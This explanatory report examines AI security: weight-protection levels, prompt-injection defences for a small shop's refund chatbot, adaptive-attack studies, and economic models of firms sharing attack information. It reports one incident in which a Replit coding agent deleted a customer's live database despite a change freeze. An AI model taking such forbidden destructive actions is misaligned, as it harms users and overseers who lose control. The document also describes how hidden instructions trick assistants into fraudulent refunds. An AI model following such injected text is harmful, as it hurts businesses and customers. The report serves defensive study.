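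RAND's study set out five security levels for protecting model weights, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker. RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights and asked experts how feasible each was for each class. A defence against a route then belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use that route. Some routes, such as model extraction, are specific to AI, but many have little to do with machine learning. They include bribery, wiretaps, armed break-ins and a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device.

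Gekker and colleagues estimate how long an AI company would need to reach the top three levels. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, plainly describes several of the attackers. Nevo explains what level 2 would and would not stop in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Estimated time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No estimate |
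| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No estimate |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | About one year, with private money |
| 4 | Highly sophisticated attackers, short of a leading state's top-priority operations | Two to three years, with private money |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | At least five years, with government support |

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn level 5 into detailed requirements, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations, so even level 5 does not guarantee protection.

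The times are expert estimates and fairly uncertain, especially for level 5. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced AI systems and defend them against the most capable states, so the five-year estimate can't be based on a finished example. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed more about states. Most of them agreed only that the feasibility of the AI-specific routes was very uncertain.

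Sella Nevo led the RAND study, is a senior author of the paper by Gekker and colleagues, and wrote the essay on level 5, so the three works should not count as independent confirmation of one another. Three of his co-authors on that paper work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and governments. They disclose that some of the recommendations could expand Irregular's market, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. People with a different stake might have arrived at different estimates, though this does not mean that the existing ones are wrong.

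The levels also cover only the theft of weights. RAND deliberately left out data poisoning and most prompt injection, so a provider could reach level 5 and its model might still be tricked into refunding a purchase that nobody made.

Reaching level 5 takes authority as well as money. Nevo estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. According to Gekker and colleagues, they would also need isolated computers at secure sites and counterintelligence officers who can detect foreign infiltration, which a private company cannot arrange by itself. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach beyond weights to the know-how behind models, some of which an employee could give away in a brief conversation.

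### Why companies spend too little

A company might decline to pay for better protection even if it could afford it. Suppose a defence that costs $10 million a year reduces the company's expected losses by $6 million and those of its customers and the public by $20 million. Society as a whole would gain $16 million a year, but the company would lose $4 million. Economists call the effect on other people an externality. A company that ignores it will spend too little on security even if it calculates its own interests perfectly.

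Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model to use in a future war. The backdoor would not hurt the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer has little commercial reason to look for it. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that do not. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties. Nevo says that level would not stop a cybercrime syndicate or a dishonest employee.

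The argument has limits, because weights can be worth billions of dollars to AI companies, which gives them strong reasons to guard against theft. The externality also does not explain every lapse. Revoking the exposed key in May would have cost LiteLLM almost nothing, so leaving it active looks like a simple mistake. Underfunding is a more plausible worry for public services such as PyPI. The two security specialists who wrote PyPI's report on the March attack hold posts supported by an outside funder, and they end the report by asking organisations that use PyPI for donations.

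Sharing does little to solve this problem. Companies that exchange designs for defences can save some development costs, but each still has to pay to install and run them, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Somebody therefore has to pay companies for that benefit or require them to provide it. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could share the cost, promise to buy from companies that reach a given level of security, or set minimum requirements for all companies. A minimum would also help with the competitive problem, since no company would fall behind by being the only one to pay.

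## How much can a developer do without joining a sharing group?

A company cannot see attacks on other firms or inspect a model it rents, but it does decide what the model may do inside its own product. The best case for self-reliance starts with that control. If an attacker gains almost nothing by tricking the model, the company has much less need to know who the attackers are or what they have tried elsewhere. Most of the measures for limiting an attacker's gains are old, public and free to copy.

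### What counts as working alone

Hardly any developer works without other people's knowledge. Hundreds of security experts drew on thousands of real incidents to develop OWASP's latest list of risks for applications built on language models (2026). A team can follow this list without joining a sharing group, but it still relies on knowledge that other people pooled.

Nobody can secure a machine learning system, or even an ordinary website, without any such help, so it is more useful to define working alone as taking no part in any exchange. A team that works alone reads whatever is public, but it tells nobody about attacks on its own product and receives no private warnings. The question is how much protection the team loses by staying out.

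A developer who doesn't join a sharing group probably loses little where good advice changes slowly. OWASP published the third edition of its list in August 2026, and updates at that pace are frequent enough for advice such as giving a model few permissions. They are far too slow for warnings about a poisoned package that thousands of machines install within an hour. Public guidance exists only because some people contribute to it, so staying out can work for one team but would not work if everybody did it.

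### Limiting what a tricked assistant can do

Developers cannot rely on the model to recognise an attack. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next word, so nothing inside it firmly separates the developer's instructions from a stranger's email. David C thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely and should design their products on the assumption that attackers can confuse the model.

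Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn this into a principle: once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. One of their worked examples is a furniture retailer's chatbot, so much of their advice applies to the six-person company's assistant, which a fraudster tried to trick into refunding a sofa nobody had bought.

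The company could start with least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. David C passes on the advice that when a language model processes text from somebody, its permissions should drop to that person's. A customer cannot refund whichever order they like, so an assistant reading their complaint should not be able to either. The company could replace its general refund tool with one that works only on the logged-in customer's own orders and pays only to the original card. Ordinary code would enforce both limits. The hidden text might still persuade the model to request the refund, but no money would move, because the fraudster never bought a sofa. A fraudster who did buy one might still get the money back and keep the sofa. Permissions also would not stop the assistant from saying something embarrassing that a customer posts online.

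The company can also separate its trusted instructions from the complaint, most easily by marking the complaint as data within the prompt. This makes attacks harder, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that separating instructions from data would stop many prompt injections but is unlikely to solve the problem fully.

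A stricter design uses two models. The first has no tools. It reads the complaint and fills in a form with an order number and a reason from a fixed list. The second has the tools but sees only the form. The form accepts nothing else, so hidden instructions in the complaint cannot reach the second model. The fraudster can still get the first model to select "arrived damaged", but lying in the complaint would achieve the same thing. This is ordinary refund fraud, which shops already know how to handle. The protection weakens if the form has a box for free text, and customers whose problem is not on the list will need to speak to a person.

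Some assistants also write and run code, for example to work out delivery dates from a spreadsheet. This code should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no passwords and only the network access the code needs. A sandbox would have limited the damage in both IBM penetration tests. It does not protect the data the code has to use, so a tricked model can still include another customer's address in its answer. It also needs upkeep, because somebody has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The shop's assistant probably does not need to run code, and leaving the feature out is safer than isolating it.

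Another option is to have a shop employee approve refunds. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of the 21 agent products they examined asked for a person's approval. Approval only helps if the person reads the request, and the evidence is discouraging. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request per session was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

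The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been more careless than usual, and Anthropic was making the case for an automated check it had built. Neither point easily explains why testers got worse as the session went on. People do seem to pay attention to some questions. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. The shop should therefore ask its employees about only a few refunds, perhaps those above $200, and leave the rest to fixed rules. A fraudster could then keep each refund below $200, so the shop would also want a daily limit on the total refunded.

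Logging helps the company notice attacks that its other measures fail to stop. David C suggests recording tool use and possibly all of the model's inputs and outputs. Attackers usually have to refine their wording, so a run of failed refund requests may reveal an attack before it succeeds. With good logs, whoever does the shop's accounts could trace missing money to a particular complaint instead of assuming a software error. But logs can't help prevent attacks unless somebody reads them, and they only cover attacks on this one product.

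Finally, the company can check where its components and data come from. It can fix the versions of the libraries it installs, wait a few days before using new versions, and record who wrote each document that the assistant consults. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk from a shop's internal documents low, partly because the shop could find out which employee had planted an instruction. That reasoning fails if the assistant also searches product reviews, which outsiders write. Origin checks might not have caught LiteLLM's malicious October release, which LiteLLM's own system had signed, and they cannot reveal a backdoor in a rented model. Even if someone triggered such a backdoor, the refund tool would still block a refund for a sofa that the customer had not bought.

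These measures work well for the shop because its assistant has a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. The developer of an agent that reads any email and runs any command cannot list the legitimate actions in advance. An agent's permissions also tend to widen with use. Wang, Li and Tian describe how users click "always allow" to avoid interruptions, and no product they examined had a principled way of narrowing permissions again.

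### How well models resist by themselves

Models have become much better at ignoring hidden instructions, but they are still vulnerable to attackers who change their approach when it fails. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 the fixed sets of attacks researchers used as tests had stopped working on the leading models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against attackers who adapted, and the attacks' success rate rose from nearly zero to more than 90%.

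The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares several defences on one small model. On average across these defences, the most effective fixed attack on each succeeded 21.7% of the time, and the most effective adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models in November 2026. A team of AI agents attacked each model in 100 scenarios, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. An attack succeeded if the model took an action unrelated to the user's request. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, resisting every attempt in 66 scenarios. Three models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each did so in one scenario.

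These figures make the shop's position look worse than it is. The researchers had switched off the protections that Google places around its models, and they chose mostly harmless actions, which there is less reason to refuse than a theft. They also let the attackers keep trying. Gemini 4 Argon held out in 87 scenarios over the first 150 attempts, compared with 66 over the full set of attempts, so a company that blocks accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages would make this kind of attack much harder. However, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by weaker Gemini models within 150 attempts. Its lower score came from attacks by a copy of itself, so resistance may fall again as attackers get better models.

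Some vendors report much better results. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models running with the automated check. But the testers had developed those attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to these three. The result is encouraging for defence against attacks that criminals reuse, and it does not contradict the findings on determined attackers.

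*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares nine defensive set-ups across more than 20,000 attacks by an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which examined each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a secret that the developer can specify exactly. It would not catch a wrongful refund, because the code would have to check the order rather than the wording of the reply.

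### Old weaknesses and cheap fixes

A developer can do all this without secret intelligence, and much of what goes wrong in AI products also went wrong in earlier software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 public security notices that mentioned language models or related software, published between January 2025 and January 2026, and found no new type of coding error. The most common errors included letting an outsider's text run as a command and loading saved data in a way that can run code hidden inside it. Programmers have had standard remedies for both for many years.

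The method partly explains this result, because the official categories describe errors in code and don't cover bad decisions by a model. When the researchers read 100 of the notices with AI-specific risks in mind, they found prompt injection in 18% and excessive permissions or autonomy in 20%. Often the flaw was a familiar coding mistake that could be exploited in a new way. For example, an attacker's text might steer the model's output, which the surrounding program then ran without checking.

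Evidence about actual attacks is similar. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) cites research in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is still first on OWASP's 2026 list, but would not make the top ten if risks were ranked only by recorded incidents. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting these attacks hard, so that fewer succeed and become public. This may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals tried them.

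Many failures involve no attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of incidents involving AI agents. Of the 72 incidents that had caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In one, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a period when the customer had forbidden changes. The report attributed the deletion to the agent's development work and the live site sharing a database. The researchers rebuilt many of the incidents offline and ran current models through them. The models did no harm when a user had to confirm actions or when software tracked where data came from and where it went.

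These were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals attack AI products. But the same precautions help against accidents and attacks. The researchers advise developers to keep passwords for live systems out of an agent's reach, which would also limit what an attacker could do by hijacking the agent.

Developers often know about the risks but do not act on them. For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them write code with an AI assistant. None of those they watched included security requirements in the first prompt, even when they had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. The sample is small and the tasks were artificial, but the problem looks more like habit than missing information.

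With little effort, a developer can write security requirements once and reuse them. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested this with two AI coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. Each tool built 100 web applications twice, once from a plain specification and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, for a total of 400 applications. Automated scanners reported about 20 problems per application without the paragraph and 13.5 with it. Adjusted for the tool, the programming language and the complexity of the application, the reduction was 35%. Serious problems in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

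As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the number of outside packages that each application directly relied on, from about three to more than six, and serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. The tools often added login systems to applications that had no users. All the serious warnings from newly added packages traced back to three of them, each of which has a substitute. The 12 applications that used only substitutes had no serious package warnings. Naming the packages in the prompt might therefore avoid most of the extra risk, though 12 applications is a small sample.

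This experiment concerns ordinary web security problems, such as missing cookie protections, and is not evidence about attacks on models. Andročec also did not check whether anyone could exploit the problems the scanners reported. Even so, one reusable paragraph removed a third of them with very little effort.

### Leaving it to the vendors

If developers don't add such a paragraph, the makers of their tools could add it for them. Something similar happened with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites because of better defaults and methods. Individual web developers could benefit from these improvements without exchanging intelligence about attackers.

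Prompt injection has no equally complete fix, so better defaults cannot eliminate it. They can still give an agent few permissions, isolate the code it runs and block obviously dangerous actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made its automated check the default for new sessions of its coding agent on several plans, so it now protects many people who have never thought about the risk. In the experiment where testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the check blocked 89%.

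*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* compares seven AI tools and finds large differences in whether they isolate code, warn users and keep logs. Claude Desktop had strong protections, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible to several attacks. A developer who chooses a tool for its price or convenience may never learn of these differences.

A company can also buy protection as a service, for example a filter that screens everything its assistant reads. Such a service could do part of a coalition's job. If one vendor filtered messages for all 20 firms facing the same campaign in the earlier example, it could examine every attempt and update the filter for everyone, without the firms talking to each other. However, David C warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and recommends vendors who understand how their product reduces the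 risk. Even with a filter, the shop would still have to decide its own refund policy.

The main objection is that all this makes developers depend on a few large companies. A vendor can raise its prices or keep to itself what it learns from its customers. Anthropic stopped charging several groups of users for its check when it made the check the default, and it could reverse either decision. A mistake in a widely used filter would also expose all its users at once.

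These are real drawbacks, but the alternative is probably worse for the six-person company. It could depend less on its model provider by running a model with downloadable weights, but those Kurakin and colleagues tested were much easier to trick than the best Gemini model, and the company would have to take over the provider's security work. A team of six that turned down its vendors' protections would be more likely to go without than to build its own. The company can accept those protections and still keep the limits on refunds in its own code, where they will hold even if the vendor's filter fails.

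## Why would competitors share what they know about attacks?

A company that stays out of every exchange misses other firms' warnings but avoids the drawbacks of sending its own. Somebody has to write the report, a leak could embarrass the company, and most of the benefit goes to the recipients, who may be its competitors. Economists have studied this problem since the early 2000s, mostly for ordinary cyberattacks. Laube and Böhme surveyed their work in *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing* (2017) and concluded that organisations often share less than would be best for society.

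### Two firms with something to tell each other

Suppose two firms sell competing customer-service assistants, and each has discovered an attack that the other has not seen. A firm that sends a warning gives up 3 units of value in staff time, risk to its reputation and lost advantage over its rival, and a firm that receives one gains 5 units.

| | Firm B shares | Firm B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A shares** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −3, B gets 5 |
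| **Firm A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets −3 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If both firms share, each gains 5 from the other's information and loses 3 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 2. But Firm A does better by withholding, whatever Firm B does. If B shares, A gets 5 instead of 2, and if B withholds, A gets 0 instead of −3. The same is true for B, so neither shares and both get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

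The firms have more reason to share if they find new attacks every month. Suppose each shares until the other withholds, and then stops for good. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next round, so that a gain of 1 next month is worth δ now. Sharing in every round is worth

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

A firm that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ ≥ 3/5. In general, the threshold is the cost of sharing divided by its value to the recipient. If legal protection cut the cost from 3 to 1, the threshold would fall to 1/5.

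A manager who discounts the future by 10% a year gives next month's gains a weight of about 0.992, well above the threshold of 3/5. Impatience alone is therefore unlikely to stop firms that deal with each other regularly from sharing. But they must also expect the exchange to continue. If both knew which round would be the last, neither would have a reason to share in it. Expecting that, neither would share in the round before, and so on back to the first.

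A firm must also be able to tell when its partner is withholding. This is difficult because a partner that reports nothing may have noticed nothing. If a firm detects withholding with probability q, the threshold becomes 3 / (3 + 2q). The threshold is 0.75 when firms detect half of all withholding, and 0.993 when they detect one case in a hundred, which is too high even for the patient manager.

Patience cannot make sharing worthwhile if a warning costs more to send than it is worth to the recipient. As Musser and colleagues pointed out, an attack that works on one version of a model may fail on another. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, an economic analysis for the US Congress, notes that information shared about ordinary cyberattacks may also not apply to the firms that receive it, or may be hard for them to use. If each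 warning in the example has only a 50% chance of applying to the recipient's product, it is worth 2.5 on average but costs 3 to send. Cutting the cost to 1 would make sharing worthwhile again, with a threshold of 0.4.

### Does sharing make firms spend less on security?

The example assumes that the firm already has a warning to share. In practice, a firm spends money to discover attacks, and warnings from others may change how much it spends. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) presents one of the two founding models of this problem. Two firms each choose the security budget that minimises the sum of that budget and the expected loss from a breach. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other. The model assumes that a breach at one firm does not affect the other's sales, so it leaves out the most obvious reason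 for rivals to keep quiet, which is that one may gain customers when the other is breached.

In the simplest version, shared information replaces a firm's own spending dollar for dollar. If two firms would each spend $10 million without sharing, and sharing lets half of each firm's spending also benefit the other, each firm then spends about $6.7 million, because 6.7 plus half of 6.7 is about 10. Both firms save a third of their budgets but are no safer than they would be without sharing.

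Sharing can also improve security. In another version, shared information reduces the risk that remains after a firm's own spending. If a breach would cost 100, a firm on its own would spend 9 and have a 10% chance of a breach. If the firms share three-quarters of what they learn, each spends 4 and the chance falls to 5%.

But Gordon and colleagues also give an example in which security gets worse. The firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than it expects to lose. The model counts only the members' own costs, so a coalition could satisfy all its members while leaving the users of their products slightly less safe.

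All these results assume that somebody enforces the sharing. When the firms choose for themselves, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, even though the model puts no direct cost on disclosure. This happens because the more one firm shares, the less the other needs to spend, and the less information it then has to share in return. Each firm would rather free-ride, benefiting from the other's work without contributing.

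As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that the others suffer, minus a fixed subsidy. The subsidy equals the losses the others would expect if every member spent and shared the ideal amount, so the charge and subsidy cancel out on average if they all do. A member that withheld a warning would pay for the resulting damage. The scheme is neat in theory, but the coalition would have to verify every loss and know how spending affects each member's risk, and nobody has such figures for prompt injection.

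### When sharing helps to sell the product

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) restored competition for customers to the analysis in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* and got a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms with similar products decide how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Shared information may leak and frighten customers away, but customers also trust a firm more when they know it is working with a competitor to prevent attacks. One firm's sharing then encourages the other to share more and spend more on security, the opposite of what Gordon and colleagues found.

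The incentive to share is stronger for larger firms and, surprisingly, for closer competitors. When Firm A shares, demand for Firm B's product rises and B charges more, which lets A charge more too. This matters most to firms that compete fiercely on price. Customers pay more for better security, but Gal-Or and Ghose find that society is still better off than with no sharing. They warn that firms must not use a coalition to agree on prices, which is a matter for antitrust law.

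The result depends on how customers react. If sharing makes them less confident in the industry, the firms share nothing. Free-riding also returns if shared information lowers a rival's cost per sale, because the rival can then cut its prices. The paper's main example is a coalition of technology companies that sell security products to large corporations, and those buyers may well care whether a supplier shares information. A bank choosing a model provider might care too, but a furniture shop choosing a chatbot probably doesn't know whether the chatbot's maker belongs to a coalition.

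Later models change some of these conclusions. *Information sharing among firms and cyber attacks* (Hausken, 2007) found that firms share more, and spend more on security, when they depend more on each other. As the total attack on them grows, both sharing and spending first rise and then fall. The first finding suggests that firms building on the same machine learning model would share more, if this makes them depend on each other in Hausken's sense.

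Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing*, showed that repeated dealings can give firms a reason to share even when nobody can be sure who is withholding information. Their two-firm game has the same structure as the example above, and they extend it to any number of firms. In one arrangement, an independent monitor publishes a rating of how fully each firm reports. A firm with a poor rating gets less from future exchanges while the others get more, so the group can punish it without ending all sharing. The monitor makes mistakes, so honest firms sometimes lose out too. In the other arrangement, which needs at least three firms, members tell one another whom they suspect. A firm's accusations do not affect its own future gains, so it has nothing to gain by lying.

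This shows only that sharing can last. A group that has never shared may stay that way, because nobody gains by starting alone. Naghizadeh and Liu also assume that monitoring is free, and they do not work out how patient the firms would have to be.

The models give different results largely because they start from different assumptions. Evidence could help researchers choose between them, but Laube and Böhme found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical tests are often missing. The models are therefore more useful for identifying what could make sharing fail than for predicting how much firms will share.

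### What is different about AI

According to Gekker and colleagues, a small number of leading AI companies hold much of the most important security knowledge. In some ways this should make sharing easier, because a few companies that expect to deal with one another for years can keep track of who contributes. But if one of them withholds what it knows, the others miss a large part of that knowledge, and smaller organisations can't replace it, however many take part.

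These companies are also intense rivals, and a useful warning may reveal more than the attack. A provider that explains how it made a model resist a jailbreak may have to describe training methods that competitors would like to copy. Explaining how it detects adversarial distillation would be riskier still, since a company that copies models could use the explanation to avoid detection. In the two-firm example, a firm could easily lose more than 5 by sending such a warning, and then even a permanent relationship would not make it worth sending.

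A warning can also lose its value quickly. Gekker and colleagues write that a vulnerability may become irrelevant within months as companies change their models and how they use them. If lawyers take three months to approve a report, the recipients may already have moved to a new model. Waiting makes disclosure safer for the sender, because an old attack does less harm if it leaks, but it also removes much of the reason to send the warning.

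Leaks are particularly worrying because developers often cannot patch a flaw in a model, so a leaked jailbreak may keep working. A database of such attacks would be very useful to criminals, so Gekker and colleagues recommend treating the sharing system as a valuable target for attackers.

Organisations that share security information have had leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how the security firm NGSS cut ties with CERT, a reporting centre sponsored by the US government, in January 2003. NGSS said CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors. In another case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in software from Sun Microsystems and posted the details to a public mailing list.

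Larger groups notice more attacks, but they also have more people who can leak. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 20 members (1 − 0.99^20) and about 63% with 100. In the earlier example, where half of all attack campaigns were invisible to everyone, 20 firms together noticed 44% of campaigns and 100 firms noticed almost 50%. The extra 80 members would therefore add about six percentage points of detection and more than triple the risk of a leak. These numbers are invented, but the risk of a leak can plausibly keep growing after new members have stopped adding much detection.

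The calculation assumes that every member receives the full details of every report. A coalition could instead accept reports from 100 firms and send the full details to only 20 of them. It would keep most of the benefit of wide reporting at much less risk, though the other 80 firms would have less reason to report.

### Designing a coalition that firms will use

Each of the usual designs for a sharing body reduces the drawbacks of sharing or makes free-riding harder. Gekker and colleagues recommend most of these designs for AI but do not measure what they cost.

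With anonymous reporting, a central office removes the sender's name before passing a report on, much as FS-ISAC does for financial firms. But there are so few leading AI companies that recipients may be able to guess the sender from the kind of model or defence involved. The office would then have to remove those details too, although recipients need them to judge whether their own products are at risk. Recipients also can't ask the sender questions unless the office relays messages, which takes time. Reports from small application developers need much less detail removed, because a report about a tricked refund assistant could have come from any of thousands of companies.

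Under tiered access, a few trusted members receive the full report and everyone else receives a summary. This reduces the risk of leaks, but fewer organisations benefit and somebody has to write two versions. Little is lost if each recipient gets the information it can act on. A model provider needs the exact text of an attack to train its model against it. The furniture shop only needs to be told to stop automatic refunds until further notice. The six-person software company is a harder case because it may need the attack text to test its own filters, but it probably lacks the staff or security checks that a coalition would want from its most trusted members.

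A neutral host can do both jobs, as well as check reports, combine them and keep track of who contributes. It could act as what Naghizadeh and Liu call the monitor. Companies may tell a host things they would not tell a rival, but they have to trust it, and NGSS's experience with CERT suggests that they will leave if they don't. A host also adds a step between the sender and the recipient, and it needs staff who understand both machine learning and security, who are scarce. Its funding matters too, because in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, a body that aims to maximise its members' joint profits chooses more sharing than the firms would choose separately, but less than would be best for society.

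To deal with free-riding, a coalition can charge fees, require members to report incidents, or give more information to those that contribute more. *Shall we collaborate?* (2016), which models the decision to share as a game, describes earlier proposals to show firms the benefits of reciprocity or to make them share through regulation. Either is easier to apply to the quantity of reports than to their quality, because a member can meet a quota with trivial reports. Requiring members to disclose every attack they find may also discourage them from looking for attacks.

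Strict rules about contributing also shut out companies that have little to offer. This may be unnecessary, because the other members lose nothing when a six-person company reads a summary without contributing, as long as the summary is safe to publish. Free-riding does more damage when a large provider withholds something that nobody else could have found. A coalition could therefore require its largest members to contribute and let small developers read the summaries without doing so.

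Even a well-designed coalition has to choose between sending a warning quickly and checking it first. Gekker and colleagues favour speed over completeness, which makes sense when a finding may be out of date within months. Faster warnings bring more false alarms, though, and these do little harm only if the response is easy to reverse. A shop can switch off automatic refunds for an afternoon with little disruption, but a provider should want much better evidence before it retrains a model.

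## What do the leading AI companies share in private?

Six of the largest AI companies agreed in March 2025 to share security information in private through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The members compete fiercely, but sharing should be easier because there are few of them and the Forum can pass messages between them.

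### What the agreement covers

The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out the terms of the voluntary agreement with its members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, it tried simpler briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for instance, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The final agreement covers three kinds of information.

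| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function | A prompt that makes a model ignore its restrictions |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a frontier model or to manipulate it | An internet address that an attacker is using |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | A new model's ability to help somebody make a chemical weapon |

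The first two categories cover attacks on AI systems. The third mostly covers harm that people could do with AI, but it also includes models acting autonomously.

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow, to manage serious risks to national security and public safety. A trick that makes a shop's AI assistant refund a sofa is probably too minor to qualify, but the same trick might well qualify if it could hijack an agent with access to a power company's network.

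Members also accept limits on what they do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all meant to make models safer or more secure. A company that receives a jailbreak may use it to test its own model, improve its filters or create training data that closes a known safety gap, but it may not use what it learns to make its model better at writing code.

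This rule partly addresses the worry that a useful warning will reveal training methods a competitor would like to copy. But it looks hard to enforce, because engineers cannot forget a good idea and companies have no obvious way to inspect a rival's training. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and keep members within antitrust law, but describes them only in general terms.

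### How sharing differs from reporting

Much of the May brief distinguishes information sharing from two activities that people often confuse with it. Suppose a provider's testers find a jailbreak that gets their model to write working malware. Telling the other members, who can then test their own models, is information sharing. It is voluntary and continuous, and every participant can both give and receive.

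Now suppose criminals use the jailbreak to attack a hospital. A law may require the provider to notify an authority by a deadline. This is incident reporting, which follows a specific event and usually sends information one way, from the provider to the authority. Meanwhile, the provider's staff have to block the criminals' accounts, repair the safeguard and work out what happened. This is incident response, and the provider does most of it itself, perhaps with outside lawyers and forensic specialists.

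Companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem also obliges them to tell a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and thinks voluntary channels are the better place for near misses, events that could have become security incidents but did not. It also asks governments to define reportable incidents precisely and to allow enough time for analysis.

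All this is reasonable, but also convenient for the Frontier Model Forum's members, who would have to file the reports. A company that shares voluntarily can leave out its most embarrassing incident, and nobody may ever know. The Forum does not offer its channel as a substitute for reporting. According to its slides, it told a workshop at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting.

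### What the members have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 gives the most specific account of what companies have shared through the channel. It mentions security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and "jailbreak repositories". A company can easily use a collection of jailbreaks by running every prompt in it against its own model to see which ones work. The Forum also drew on the exchanges to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, such as a biology question that either a student or a terrorist might ask.

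The update does not include the number of jailbreaks that members exchanged, and some or all of them may already have been public. In May the Frontier Model Forum added that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any. The Forum's statement is the only evidence of these improvements, though they are plausible because a company that receives a working jailbreak has good reason to fix the problem.

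In February the Forum also planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* list, whose latest entry dates from 31 July 2026, included no announcement of new participants and no second progress update. By late November the Forum does not appear to have named any outside participant. It may be running a pilot without having announced it, but nine months is a long time in an industry where a vulnerability can become irrelevant within a few months.

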